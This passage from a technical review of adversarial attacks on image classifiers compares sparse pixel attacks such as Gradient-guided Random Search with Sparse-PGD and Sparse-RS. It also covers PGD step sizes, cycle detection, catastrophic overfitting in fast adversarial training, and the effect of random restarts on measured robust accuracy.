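| ImageNet, four hardened against L∞ attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

These correlations are low even on the nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks, where the gradient is most useful for adding pixels. On ImageNet, the predicted effect sizes are nearly useless. The predictions are especially poor for the pixels that the gradient ranks highest. On one CIFAR-10 network hardened against L∞ attacks, the top 0.1% of candidates (about one pixel per image) were predicted to lower the margin by 0.461 on average, but they lowered it by only 0.072. On a hardened ImageNet ResNet-18, the top 0.1% were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 but raised it by 0.020, so an attacker who chose those pixels would have made the network's answer harder to change.

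Yan and Lau conclude that the most reliable way to use the gradient at a single pixel is to take its sign. On the nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks, the sign gives the best extreme colour two to three times as often as chance. If the three channels were independent, getting the best colour 31% of the time would mean that each channel's sign was right about two-thirds of the time. But on one hardened ImageNet ResNet-50, the sign gave the best colour only 15% of the time.

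The gradient ranks pixels better for removal than for addition on all five ImageNet networks and on five of the nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks. On the other four, all hardened against L∞ attacks, it ranks them worse for removal than for addition. The curvature bound doesn't explain the large gap on ImageNet, since restoring a pixel can be as big a change as altering it.

The gradient's errors come mostly from misestimating the effect of each individual pixel change, rather than from interactions between the swapped pixels. The sum of the true effects of one addition and one removal correlates at 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of making both changes together.

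### Gradient-guided Random Search

The attack that Yan and Lau built from these findings, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to suggest swaps and the true margin to judge them. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and repeats these operations:

1. Score each unchanged pixel by its predicted gain, the product of slope and room summed over its channels. Score each changed pixel by how little the attack should lose by restoring it.
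2. Draw some changed pixels to restore and the same number of unchanged pixels to add, favouring those with high scores.
3. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Run the network on the new image and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
5. If the margin has not fallen, exclude the pixels in that swap from further draws until the attack accepts another one.

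The attack starts by swapping 80% of the budget at a time, or 16 pixels when k = 20, and reduces this in stages to one pixel. It uses the acceptance rule from Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

The second operation draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. The temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. GRS uses T = 4 for additions and T = 1 for removals, where the gradient is often more reliable. The four features in the earlier table of slope and room had predicted gains of 0.045, 0.050, 0.160 and 0.090. At T = 4, GRS would pick them with probabilities of 19%, 20%, 36% and 25%. At T = 1, it would pick the third feature with a probability of 72%.

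The loose draw matters most on hardened ImageNet networks, where a few pixels have enormous scores. On three of the four, a temperature of 2 would concentrate the draw on effectively two of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the same temperature leaves an effective choice of about 490 to 740 pixels out of 1,004. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also makes input gradients sparser. But in Yan and Lau's measurements, the scores were not consistently more uneven on hardened CIFAR-10 networks than on the ordinary one.

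In a trial on 500 ImageNet images, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 made the attack follow the ranking more closely but also weakened it. The accuracy of two hardened ResNet-50s under attack rose from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0%.

After a failed swap, GRS excludes the pixels it just tried. The image and its gradient are unchanged, so the highest-ranked pixels would otherwise remain the most likely candidates. Excluding them moves the search to lower-ranked pixels. If too few pixels remain for the next swap, GRS clears the exclusions.

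### Results against other attacks

Yan and Lau compared the attacks on 18 main settings: 13 combinations of network and budget on CIFAR-10, and five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels. Every attack had 10,000 iterations or queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy in eight of these settings, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each figure was measured on 1,000 or 2,000 images.

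| Network and budget | GRS | sAA | Projected Sparse-PGD | Unprojected Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sigma-zero | PGD-0 | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-hardened ResNet-18, 20 | 4.6% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 15.7% | 7.2% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-hardened ResNet-18, 20 | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 58.4% |
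| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD training, 20 | 34.8% | 35.2% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD training with TRADES, 20 | 58.0% | 61.3% | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, hardened ResNet-50, 50 | 7.7% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% | 36.6% | 34.1% |
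| ImageNet, hardened transformer, 50 | 26.4% | 28.4% | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

GRS was stronger than the full ensemble in eight of the 18 settings, weaker in one, and indistinguishable from it in nine, according to a significance test on the images that only one of the two attacks broke. It was at least as strong as the ensemble's best single member in 17 settings. GRS also used less computation, with 30,000 forward passes per image compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble, counting a backward pass as two. On three CIFAR-10 networks, it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as the three members together. Yan and Lau ran each member on every image, so the usual procedure of skipping images already broken would narrow this gap.

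The comparisons with sigma-zero and GreedyPixel are less fair. Sigma-zero minimises the number of changed channels instead of pixels, and here it counted as successful only if its result fit within the pixel budget. GreedyPixel has no pixel budget, so Yan and Lau confined it to the first k pixels of its ranking, where the gradient's predictions are poorest. Its weak results are evidence against ranking pixels only once when the budget is tight, but they don't measure how well GreedyPixel does at its usual task.

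GRS was significantly weaker than the ensemble on the L2-hardened ResNet-18 in the third row. It missed 50 images that the ensemble broke, and broke 15 that the ensemble missed. The two Sparse-PGD variants did far better than Sparse-RS on this network, so the gradient was useful here to an attack that moved at every step. GRS also did worse than the ensemble on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 100 pixels, leaving 0.9% accuracy compared with 0.3%.

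Even where GRS beat the ensemble, it failed on some images that the ensemble attacked successfully. GRS left the ImageNet transformer with 26.4% accuracy, but the model classified only 23.4% of images correctly under both attacks. Testing with GRS alone therefore overstated the transformer's robustness by at least three percentage points.

### Variation over seeds

GRS makes random choices, so its result depends on the random seed. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five ImageNet networks at a budget of 50 pixels. On CIFAR-10, Yan and Lau repeated only an earlier version of the attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.55 points. That version used T = 4 for removals, allowed immediate retries and spent a quarter of its steps adjusting the colours of pixels already in use. Overall, it performed as well as the final version on CIFAR-10.

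The eight significant wins over the ensemble ranged from 1.5 to 3.3 points, well beyond this variation. The main ImageNet results are slightly too favorable, however, because they come from a seed that beat the three-seed average by 0.1 to 0.3 points on all five networks. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the three-seed average was 3.6%, one point above the ensemble's 2.6%, and GRS was significantly weaker with one of the three seeds.

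### What each rule contributes

Checking the margin before accepting a swap matters far more than any other part of GRS. When Yan and Lau made the attack accept every swap, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on the five CIFAR-10 settings they tested and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet.

Sparse-PGD might not gain as much from such a check. On every network in this experiment, GRS without the check was weaker than the projected variant of Sparse-PGD, which has no check either. The L∞-hardened ResNet-18, for example, kept 26.1% accuracy under GRS without the check and 9.4% under projected Sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD adjusts its pixel scores gradually, so it carries information from one step to the next, whereas GRS draws new pixels at each step and depends on the check to preserve its progress.

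The gradient makes a smaller contribution. Yan and Lau tested this by changing one part at a time in the earlier version of GRS on the same five CIFAR-10 settings:

| Change to the attack | Rise in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draw pixels uniformly, ignoring their scores | 0.5 to 1.3 points |
| Give new pixels random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 points |
| Use the gradient for neither | 1.3 to 5.9 points |

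Choosing the colour by the gradient's sign seems to matter somewhat more than choosing the pixel by its score. In the final version, allowing immediate retries weakened the attack by 4.0 points on the network trained against Sparse-PGD with TRADES and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three hardened ImageNet networks, but by at most 0.4 points on the other networks. Adjusting the colours of pixels already in use made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

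Early in the attack, GRS's swaps succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's on the nine hardened CIFAR-10 networks. But the scores can also slow the search. On the hardened ImageNet networks other than the transformer, drawing pixels by their scores produced 20–55% fewer accepted swaps than drawing them uniformly with the same choice of colours. These figures come from the earlier settings. Because of this weakness, Yan and Lau changed the settings to follow the removal ranking more closely and ban retries. They chose the new settings using two ImageNet networks, but the gains on three other networks were similar, at 0.9 to 1.6 points.

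### Networks trained against Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD does worst on the two networks that Zhong and Liu trained on examples it generated. For the network trained without TRADES, they ran 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD on each batch of images and adjusted the network to classify the results correctly. This network classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 75% under both variants of Sparse-PGD, and to 36.2% under Sparse-RS.

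Training of this kind can succeed by making the network less sensitive to changes in any pixel, or by changing its gradient so that Sparse-PGD selects harmless pixels. Both seem to have happened. These networks withstand every attack much better than the ordinary one does, but their gradients are also misleading. The rank correlations in the earlier table are negative for both adding and removing pixels, so the gradient tends to favour pixels that help the attack less than average. The gradient's sign gives the best colour no more often than chance. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient without checking the result, while Sparse-RS never uses it.

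Zhong and Liu instead attribute gradient masking under pixel budgets to the shape of the allowed set, since projecting onto it can push each update far from the gradient's direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the allowed set is the same for every network, while the gap between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS depends on how the network was trained. Sparse-PGD is at most a few points behind on networks trained against L1, L2 or L∞ attacks, but 20 to 40 points behind on networks trained on examples generated by Sparse-PGD.

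*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) supports this reading with a more extreme case. Zhong, Huang and Liu trained a network on examples from a single step of Sparse-PGD. The network classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, so the attack made it more accurate. Under sAA, its accuracy was 0.0%. To test whether the one-step changes were too large, they scaled them down by various amounts, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The attack was changing the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of the changes would not have fixed it.

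Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with softer labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and with random noise added to the images. The table compares these networks with the two original ones at a budget of 20 pixels.

| Training | Steps per example | Projected Sparse-PGD | Unprojected Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
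| Plain, soft labels | 20 | 75.1% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| TRADES | 20 | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| TRADES, soft labels and noise | 20 | 74.1% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| TRADES, soft labels and noise | 1 | 67.2% | 67.7% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

With TRADES and 20 steps, the new training reduced accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD by 10.5 points but raised it under the ensemble by 3.8. A researcher who tested only with Sparse-PGD would have concluded that the network had become less robust. In the last row, the gap between Sparse-PGD and random search has almost disappeared, so training on Sparse-PGD examples doesn't always produce a large gap.

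The gradients of the original networks may still contain useful information. On the network trained with TRADES, GRS left 58.0% accuracy and Sparse-RS 61.4%, a significant difference, and removing the gradient from GRS weakened it. Yan and Lau leave this unexplained, since none of their measurements of single moves shows an advantage from using the gradient on that network. Those measurements cover only the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps, and the gradient may become more informative later in the search.

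## What more steps add, and when they stop helping

The sparse attacks in these comparisons took up to 10,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM takes one. Extra steps let the attack follow the gradient as it changes with the image.

In the earlier example, changes a and b to two interacting features altered the loss by b − 0.2a + 10ab. Four steps of 0.05 raised the loss by 0.18, while a single step of 0.1 raised it by only 0.02.

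The loss can also curve along a single feature. Suppose that changing feature A by u and feature B by v raises the loss by

2u + 3v − 50v²

with ε = 0.05. Feature A should move as far as it can. Feature B does best at v = 0.03, and moving it further loses part of the gain. FGSM moves both by 0.05 and gains 0.125, half of the 0.25 that the gradient predicts. The largest possible gain is 0.145.

### Step size, step count and the perturbation limit

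A feature that starts at its original value can reach its limit only if T × α is at least ε, where T is the number of steps and α is the step size. A random start may place the feature at the opposite limit, 2ε away.

Setting α = ε/T lets a feature move the full ε only if the sign of its gradient never flips. A feature that takes r of its T steps backwards ends up (T − 2r)α from where it began. With ten steps of ε/10, one backward step leaves it at 0.8ε. Kurakin and colleagues' rule of thumb allows a little extra movement. At ε = 8 it takes ten steps of size 1, so a feature can step back once and still reach the limit.

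When the steps are too short, PGD can be weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data instead of images. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.30, ten steps cover only a third of the distance that FGSM covers in one. PGD became steadily stronger as α increased, and it beat FGSM at α = 0.05 and above. The paper recommends α = ε/T for future work, which lets PGD cover the full distance, but only if every step goes in the same direction.

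Steps can also be too long. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves a feature to one of its two limits, so the feature can never end up at a value in between. Feature B would jump back and forth between +0.05 and −0.05. A common compromise is α = ε/4, which takes a feature to its limit in four steps and leaves the remaining steps for corrections.

A fixed mask doesn't change this arithmetic for the features inside it, although small masks may need more steps for other reasons. In attacks that build up their mask gradually, the step count also limits how many features can change. JSMA, for example, changes two features per step, so it can change at most 2T features in T steps.

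### Why a fixed step size leads to cycles

With α = 0.02, the attack moves feature A to 0.02, then 0.04, then 0.05, where it stays. It moves feature B to 0.02 and then 0.04, where B's slope has turned negative, so the next step takes B back to 0.02. The slope there is positive again, so B keeps alternating between 0.02 and 0.04, and the gain stays at 0.14.

If the network misclassifies the image only once the loss has risen by 0.142, this attack fails however long it runs. With α = 0.004, feature B alternates between 0.028 and 0.032 instead, and the attack succeeds at step 13 with a gain of 0.1448. With α = 0.01, feature B reaches exactly 0.03, where the slope is zero, and stops moving. Smaller steps shrink or remove the oscillation, but the attack then needs more steps to bring feature A to its limit.

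Cycles like this one never end, because PGD with a fixed step size computes its next image from the current image alone. If it returns to an earlier image, it must repeat the same steps from there. If the attack keeps failing, it must eventually enter a cycle, because it can reach only a finite number of images. With α = ε/4, the change to a feature that starts at its original value and has room on both sides can take only nine values from −ε to +ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features and so about 10²⁹³¹ combinations, far too many to guarantee a cycle within any practical number of steps.

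In practice, cycles often appear early. Doldo and colleagues found them only on the boundary of the allowed set, where some features stay at their limits while others oscillate. They suspect this is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional box lies near its boundary. Many cycles had length two, like the one in the example. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

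In one of their measurements, the cosine similarity between consecutive sign vectors settled at about 0.7 during a cycle of length two on a CIFAR-10 network. For two lists of +1s and −1s, this similarity equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the features were reversing at every step. The other 85% kept the same sign, which is possible in a cycle only if they were stuck at their limits.

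### Stopping at the first repeat

Doldo and colleagues used this property to shorten PGD. Their version stores a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each perturbation and stops as soon as one recurs or the network misclassifies the image. Neither rule can lower the success rate, because a run that has returned to an earlier image without success will never succeed.

They tested 12 hardened models from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. The perturbation limit ε was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run started from the unaltered image and took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Robust accuracy was identical with and without cycle detection on all 12 models, so the table gives it once.

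| Dataset and model | Robust accuracy | Median steps, broken images | Median steps, unbroken images | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 3 | 82 | 90.8% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.27% | 3 | 79 | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | 42.70% | 3 | 88 | 89.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 3 | 578 | 41.7% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 3 | 72 | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 44.93% | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
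| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 3 | 37 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 3 | 34 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 40.22% | 3 | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 62.01% | 3 | 442 | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 3 | 40 | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 3 | 33 | 96.4% |

Most images that break do so almost at once. The means are 3 to 8 steps, higher than the medians, because a few images take much longer. On the ConvNeXt-L model, 99.9% of the steps in ordinary PGD went to images that it never broke. The step counts for ordinary PGD already exclude any steps after success, so the savings in the table come from cycle detection alone. Several popular libraries don't check for success during the run, so their users would save more.

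On the two CIFAR-100 models where cycle detection saved almost no steps, at least half of the unbroken images reached step 1,000 without a repeat. Doldo and colleagues don't explain why these models differ. Cycle detection made those runs at most 2% slower. With a cap of 100 steps instead of 1,000, it still saved 20–60% of the steps on several models.

Once PGD enters a cycle, more steps won't help, but another attack may still make the model misclassify the image. On four of the five ImageNet models, PGD came within one percentage point of the robust accuracy that RobustBench reports for a stronger ensemble of attacks. The gap was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100.

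Exact cycle detection works for only some feature-restricted attacks. It works for PGD with a fixed mask because the current image determines the next one. Sparse-PGD also keeps a score for every pixel, and these scores can change while the image stays the same, so a repeated image doesn't show that the attack is in a cycle. Momentum and fresh random choices cause the same problem.

### Shrinking the step or starting again

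Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size to escape cycles. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it, the attack starts with steps of 2ε and adds momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if less than a set share (typically 75%) of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the size did not change at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss has not risen since. In the example with α = 0.02, halving the step size would take feature B straight from 0.02 or 0.04 to its best value.

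Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with their own attack on the seven CIFAR models. Auto-PGD used five random starts and 500 steps in total per unbroken image. Plain PGD took at most 500 steps and stopped at the first cycle. A third version jumped to a new random point after each cycle until it had taken 500 steps. The table shows robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Dataset and model | Auto-PGD | PGD, stopping at a cycle | PGD, restarting after a cycle |
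|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100, Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
| CIFAR-10, R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

Plain PGD was stronger on five models and Auto-PGD on two. On four of those five, the gap was between 7 and 11 points, which is hard to attribute to an adaptive step size. Doldo and colleagues ran an existing implementation of Auto-PGD without tuning it, and mismatched settings could explain gaps this large. The results show that Auto-PGD can't replace plain PGD without a check, but they are weak evidence that adaptive steps make attacks worse.

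Restarting after a cycle, instead of stopping, lowered accuracy by another 0.10 to 0.34 points on the five models where cycles were common. On four of these, restarting took 11 to 14 times as many steps on unbroken images as stopping did. Restarting made almost no difference on the two models that rarely cycled.

### When later steps undo a success

With a step size of 0.014 in the two-feature example, feature A reaches its limit at step 4, and feature B alternates between 0.028 and 0.042. The network still misclassifies the image once the gain reaches 0.142, and the gain is 0.1448 after step 4 and 0.1378 after step 5. An attack that returns only its last image therefore succeeds with 4 steps, fails with 5, succeeds with 1,000 and fails with 1,001.

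Another step can undo a successful attack even as it raises the loss. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 40%, one rival 45% and another 15%, so it misclassifies the image. If the next step changes these to 35%, 33% and 32%, the network classifies the image correctly again. The cross-entropy still rises, from 0.92 to 1.05, because it depends only on the probability of the true class.

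Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, observed such reversals on a CIFAR-10 network. They attacked it with I-FGSM and its least-likely-class version, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and recorded two accuracies at each step. Instantaneous accuracy is the share of images that keep their original label at that step. Cumulative accuracy is the share that have kept it at every step so far, so it can never rise. Instantaneous accuracy fell more slowly, sometimes rose, and levelled off far above cumulative accuracy. An attack that returned only the image from its last step would therefore have lost many of the misclassifications it had achieved earlier.

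An attack should therefore record every image that the network misclassifies, or stop at the first one. This adds almost no computation, since the attack already runs the network at every step. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) applies a similar rule to an attack that recolours images. The attack runs for 300 steps to minimise a loss, then returns the image from the step where the loss was lowest. The loss also penalises uneven colour changes, so a smooth change that narrowly fails could in principle score better than a rougher one that succeeds. A safer rule is to return a misclassified image whenever there is one, and to choose by margin if there are several.

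### What the path of an attack reveals

The step at which each image is first misclassified can also help show whether an attack ran long enough. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD runs on three versions of a small network that classifies Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. One version was trained only on unaltered images. The other two were trained on a mix of unaltered images and PGD examples, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Each attack took 20 steps of ε/4, and the records cover 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

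| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD examples, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss followed nearly the same curve on both hardened networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in their robust accuracy at ε = 0.2, and concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a network is. But the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves would be expected. A fair test would compare the curves at ε = 0.2.

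The number of steps to failure separated the three networks more clearly. The ordinary network usually failed after the first step. Failures were scattered over the run on the network trained at ε = 0.1, and many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at ε = 0.2. This measure has an advantage over the average loss because the share of images that survive t steps is the accuracy under a t-step attack. However, the results in the table limit how much the two hardened networks can differ. At ε = 0.1, about 85% of the correctly classified images on one and 89% on the other survived PGD with three restarts, so both distributions should consist mostly of survivors.

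How much the gradient changed direction between steps was a poor guide to robustness. At the first step, consecutive gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.758 on the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at ε = 0.2. The ε = 0.2 network was more robust even though its gradient turned more sharply, which gives an attacker a reason to take more than one step. These results come from one small architecture and one dataset.

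### Testing whether the attack has converged

A simple test for convergence is to double the number of steps. If 2T steps break noticeably more images than T steps, the attack had not converged at T, and the robust accuracy measured at T was too high. Both runs should use the same step size and the same random starting points, if any, so that only the step count changes. Both should count an image as broken if the classifier mislabels it at any step. Otherwise the longer run can appear weaker because some images it broke earlier are classified correctly again by the final step.

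Doldo and colleagues ran PGD on the CIFAR models with both 500 and 1,000 steps, and 500 were enough. Doubling the count lowered robust accuracy by 0.09 and 0.08 points on the two CIFAR-100 models that rarely cycled and by 0.01 on Carmon2019. It did not change robust accuracy on the other four models.

The attack on Sanyal and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 had clearly not converged after 7 steps. On CIFAR-10, increasing the count from 7 to 20 lowered the model's accuracy from 43.1% to 31.0% at ε = 8/255, and from 28.9% to 4.5% at ε = 20/255. The step size is unclear. Their appendix gives 1/255, but seven steps of that size from the original image could not reach either limit, so the 7-step accuracy would be the same at both.

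The test has its own sampling error. If none of 1,000 unbroken images fails between step T and step 2T, the true share that would fail could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

A weak attack can still pass the test. The run with α = 0.02 on features A and B passes at any step count, though a smaller step would have succeeded. Researchers should therefore vary the step size as well. Gradient masking can also produce a false plateau. Sanyal and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 so that its internal activations stayed close to a low-dimensional space. At 20/255, its accuracy was 77.1% with 7 steps and 76.6% with 20. But 20-step attacks that used the ordinary network's gradients reduced it to 20.6%. The model's own gradients were a poor guide for the attack, and more steps along them would probably have helped little.

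### Networks that resist one step and fall to several

The number of steps also matters when an attack supplies training examples. Adversarial training with PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every step on every batch, so researchers have tried training with FGSM alone. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks but still resists single-step ones.

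De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, link the failure to a distorted loss. Once the failure sets in, the gradient at the image no longer matches the gradients at nearby points, and the loss has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction. Suppose moving a distance d in that direction raises the loss by 40d − 800d², with ε = 0.05. Extrapolating from the gradient at the image gives a rise of 2, but the full step passes the peak and leaves the loss unchanged. Half the step would have raised it by 0.5. A network with this kind of loss looks robust to FGSM, but an attack that recomputes the gradient along the way can find the peak.

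An earlier remedy added random noise within ε before the FGSM step, then clipped the total change to ε. It still failed at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping was part of the cause. If the noise has moved a feature by 0.8ε and FGSM pushes it in the same direction, clipping leaves only 0.2ε of the FGSM step. Their method uses noise of up to 2ε and does not clip the total change, so a training image can lie up to 3ε from the original. Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, the method matched or beat GradAlign, which penalises misalignment between nearby gradients, and training took a third of the time.

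The more recent *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns to give whenever a certain trigger appears. On this view, the network learns to recognise the FGSM perturbation and to classify the image correctly when it is present. Penalising large weights did not prevent the loss of robustness in late training. Clipping the weights helped for a while, but the network could lose robustness again at any point.

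### One-step training with a pixel budget

When the attack has a pixel budget, it also uses its steps to choose which pixels to change, and a single step leaves little chance to correct a bad choice. Zhong and colleagues trained a network on one-step Sparse-PGD examples, and its robust accuracy under sAA was 0.0%, which they attribute to such choices. One-step training with TRADES raised this to 31.0%, about half of what TRADES achieved with 20 steps.

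In de Jorge and colleagues' account, the loss is distorted so that a smaller change in the same direction fools the network. That can't explain this collapse, because Zhong and colleagues' scaled-down changes didn't fool the network. The one-step attack and sAA chose almost entirely different pixels. Under an L∞ limit, the failure typically sets in within a few batches, whereas here accuracy on unaltered images fluctuated throughout training.

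Methods that work against catastrophic overfitting under other perturbation limits therefore helped little here. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with GradAlign and 0.3% with de Jorge and colleagues' noise method, adapted to sparse changes. Training with a larger pixel budget made the pixels chosen by the one-step attack overlap more with those chosen by sAA. But the network trained with a 120-pixel budget classified only 32.5% of unaltered images correctly, and sAA still reduced its accuracy to zero.

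Zhong and colleagues argue that pixel budgets also make training less stable. Two perturbations of 120 pixels each may have no pixel in common, so a small update to the network can move the strongest attack to a different part of the image, which abruptly changes the next training update. They measured how far apart the parameter gradients were for one-step and multi-step examples. The average distance was 15.8 when the attack could change a single pixel, and less than 0.001 under L1, L2 and L∞ limits. Part of this gap may be a result of catastrophic overfitting rather than its cause, since the network trained with the pixel budget had already overfitted in this way and the other three had not.

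More steps alone don't prevent catastrophic overfitting. At a training budget of 40 pixels, it also occurred when training on 20-step examples, unless the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. Soft labels improved one-step training the most. Adding them to plain training raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, and adding noise as well raised it to 43.8%. One-step training with TRADES, soft labels and noise came within 2.5 points of the same recipe with 20 steps, and took 50 minutes instead of 5 hours and 22 minutes.

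The remaining gap depends on the data. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, and with a budget of 12 pixels, Zhong and colleagues' best one-step network reached 67.8% robust accuracy and their best 20-step network reached 77.6%.

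## Random starts, restarts and variation between runs

An attacker can use 1,000 steps in one run or split them into ten runs of 100 steps from different starting points. Each additional run on the same image is a restart. The image counts as broken if any run succeeds, so adding restarts never raises the measured robust accuracy.

Researchers also repeat whole experiments with new random seeds, score each repeat separately, and report the mean and spread of the scores. The spread shows how much a single result depends on the seed. When the classifier itself is random, an attacker can also send it the same finished image many times, hoping for a different answer.

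### Where chance enters

FGSM and I-FGSM are deterministic when they start from the unaltered image. In PGD, only the starting point is random, and choosing it takes one random number for each feature the attack may change.

The earlier example with features A and B shows how much the random start can matter. Once A is at its limit, B has to lie between about 0.022 and 0.038 for the loss to rise by the required 0.142. With α = 0.02, PGD from the unaltered image never succeeded, because B kept alternating between 0.02 and 0.04. From a random start, B still alternates between two values 0.02 apart, but the start determines which two. If B starts at 0.005, it alternates between 0.025 and 0.045, and the attack succeeds. About 77% of random starts succeed, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of two independent starts will.

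Sparse attacks often use more randomness. Sparse-RS and GRS choose both the initial pixels and every swap at random, so two runs that start with the same pixels can end with different ones. When Sparse-PGD redraws its pixel scores, it in effect partially restarts within the run.

Other attacks use randomness only from the second run onwards. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which starts its first run at the unaltered image and its later runs at random points nearby. A single run of such an attack gives the same result for every seed, but restarts may still fool the classifier on more images.

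### What a small spread can hide

Suppose an attack on 100 images always breaks 40, never breaks another 50, and breaks each of the remaining ten with probability 0.2 per run. One run breaks 42 images on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.3. Over five independent runs, each uncertain image has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 probability of being broken at least once, so the runs together break about 47 images. Restarts therefore lower robust accuracy from 58% to about 53%, even though the results of single runs vary little.

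The spread between runs does contain information about restarts, but it is easy to misread. Let pᵢ be the probability that one run breaks image i, and suppose that outcomes on different images are independent. The variance of the number of broken images (the square of the standard deviation) is then the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The probability that the first run misses image i and a second run breaks it is also pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the expected number of newly broken images equals the variance, which is 1.6 in the example.

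With 10,000 images in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 13 images, or 0.13 percentage points, while the second run still adds 160 images, or 1.6 points. A larger test set therefore reduces the spread in percentage points but doesn't make restarts less useful.

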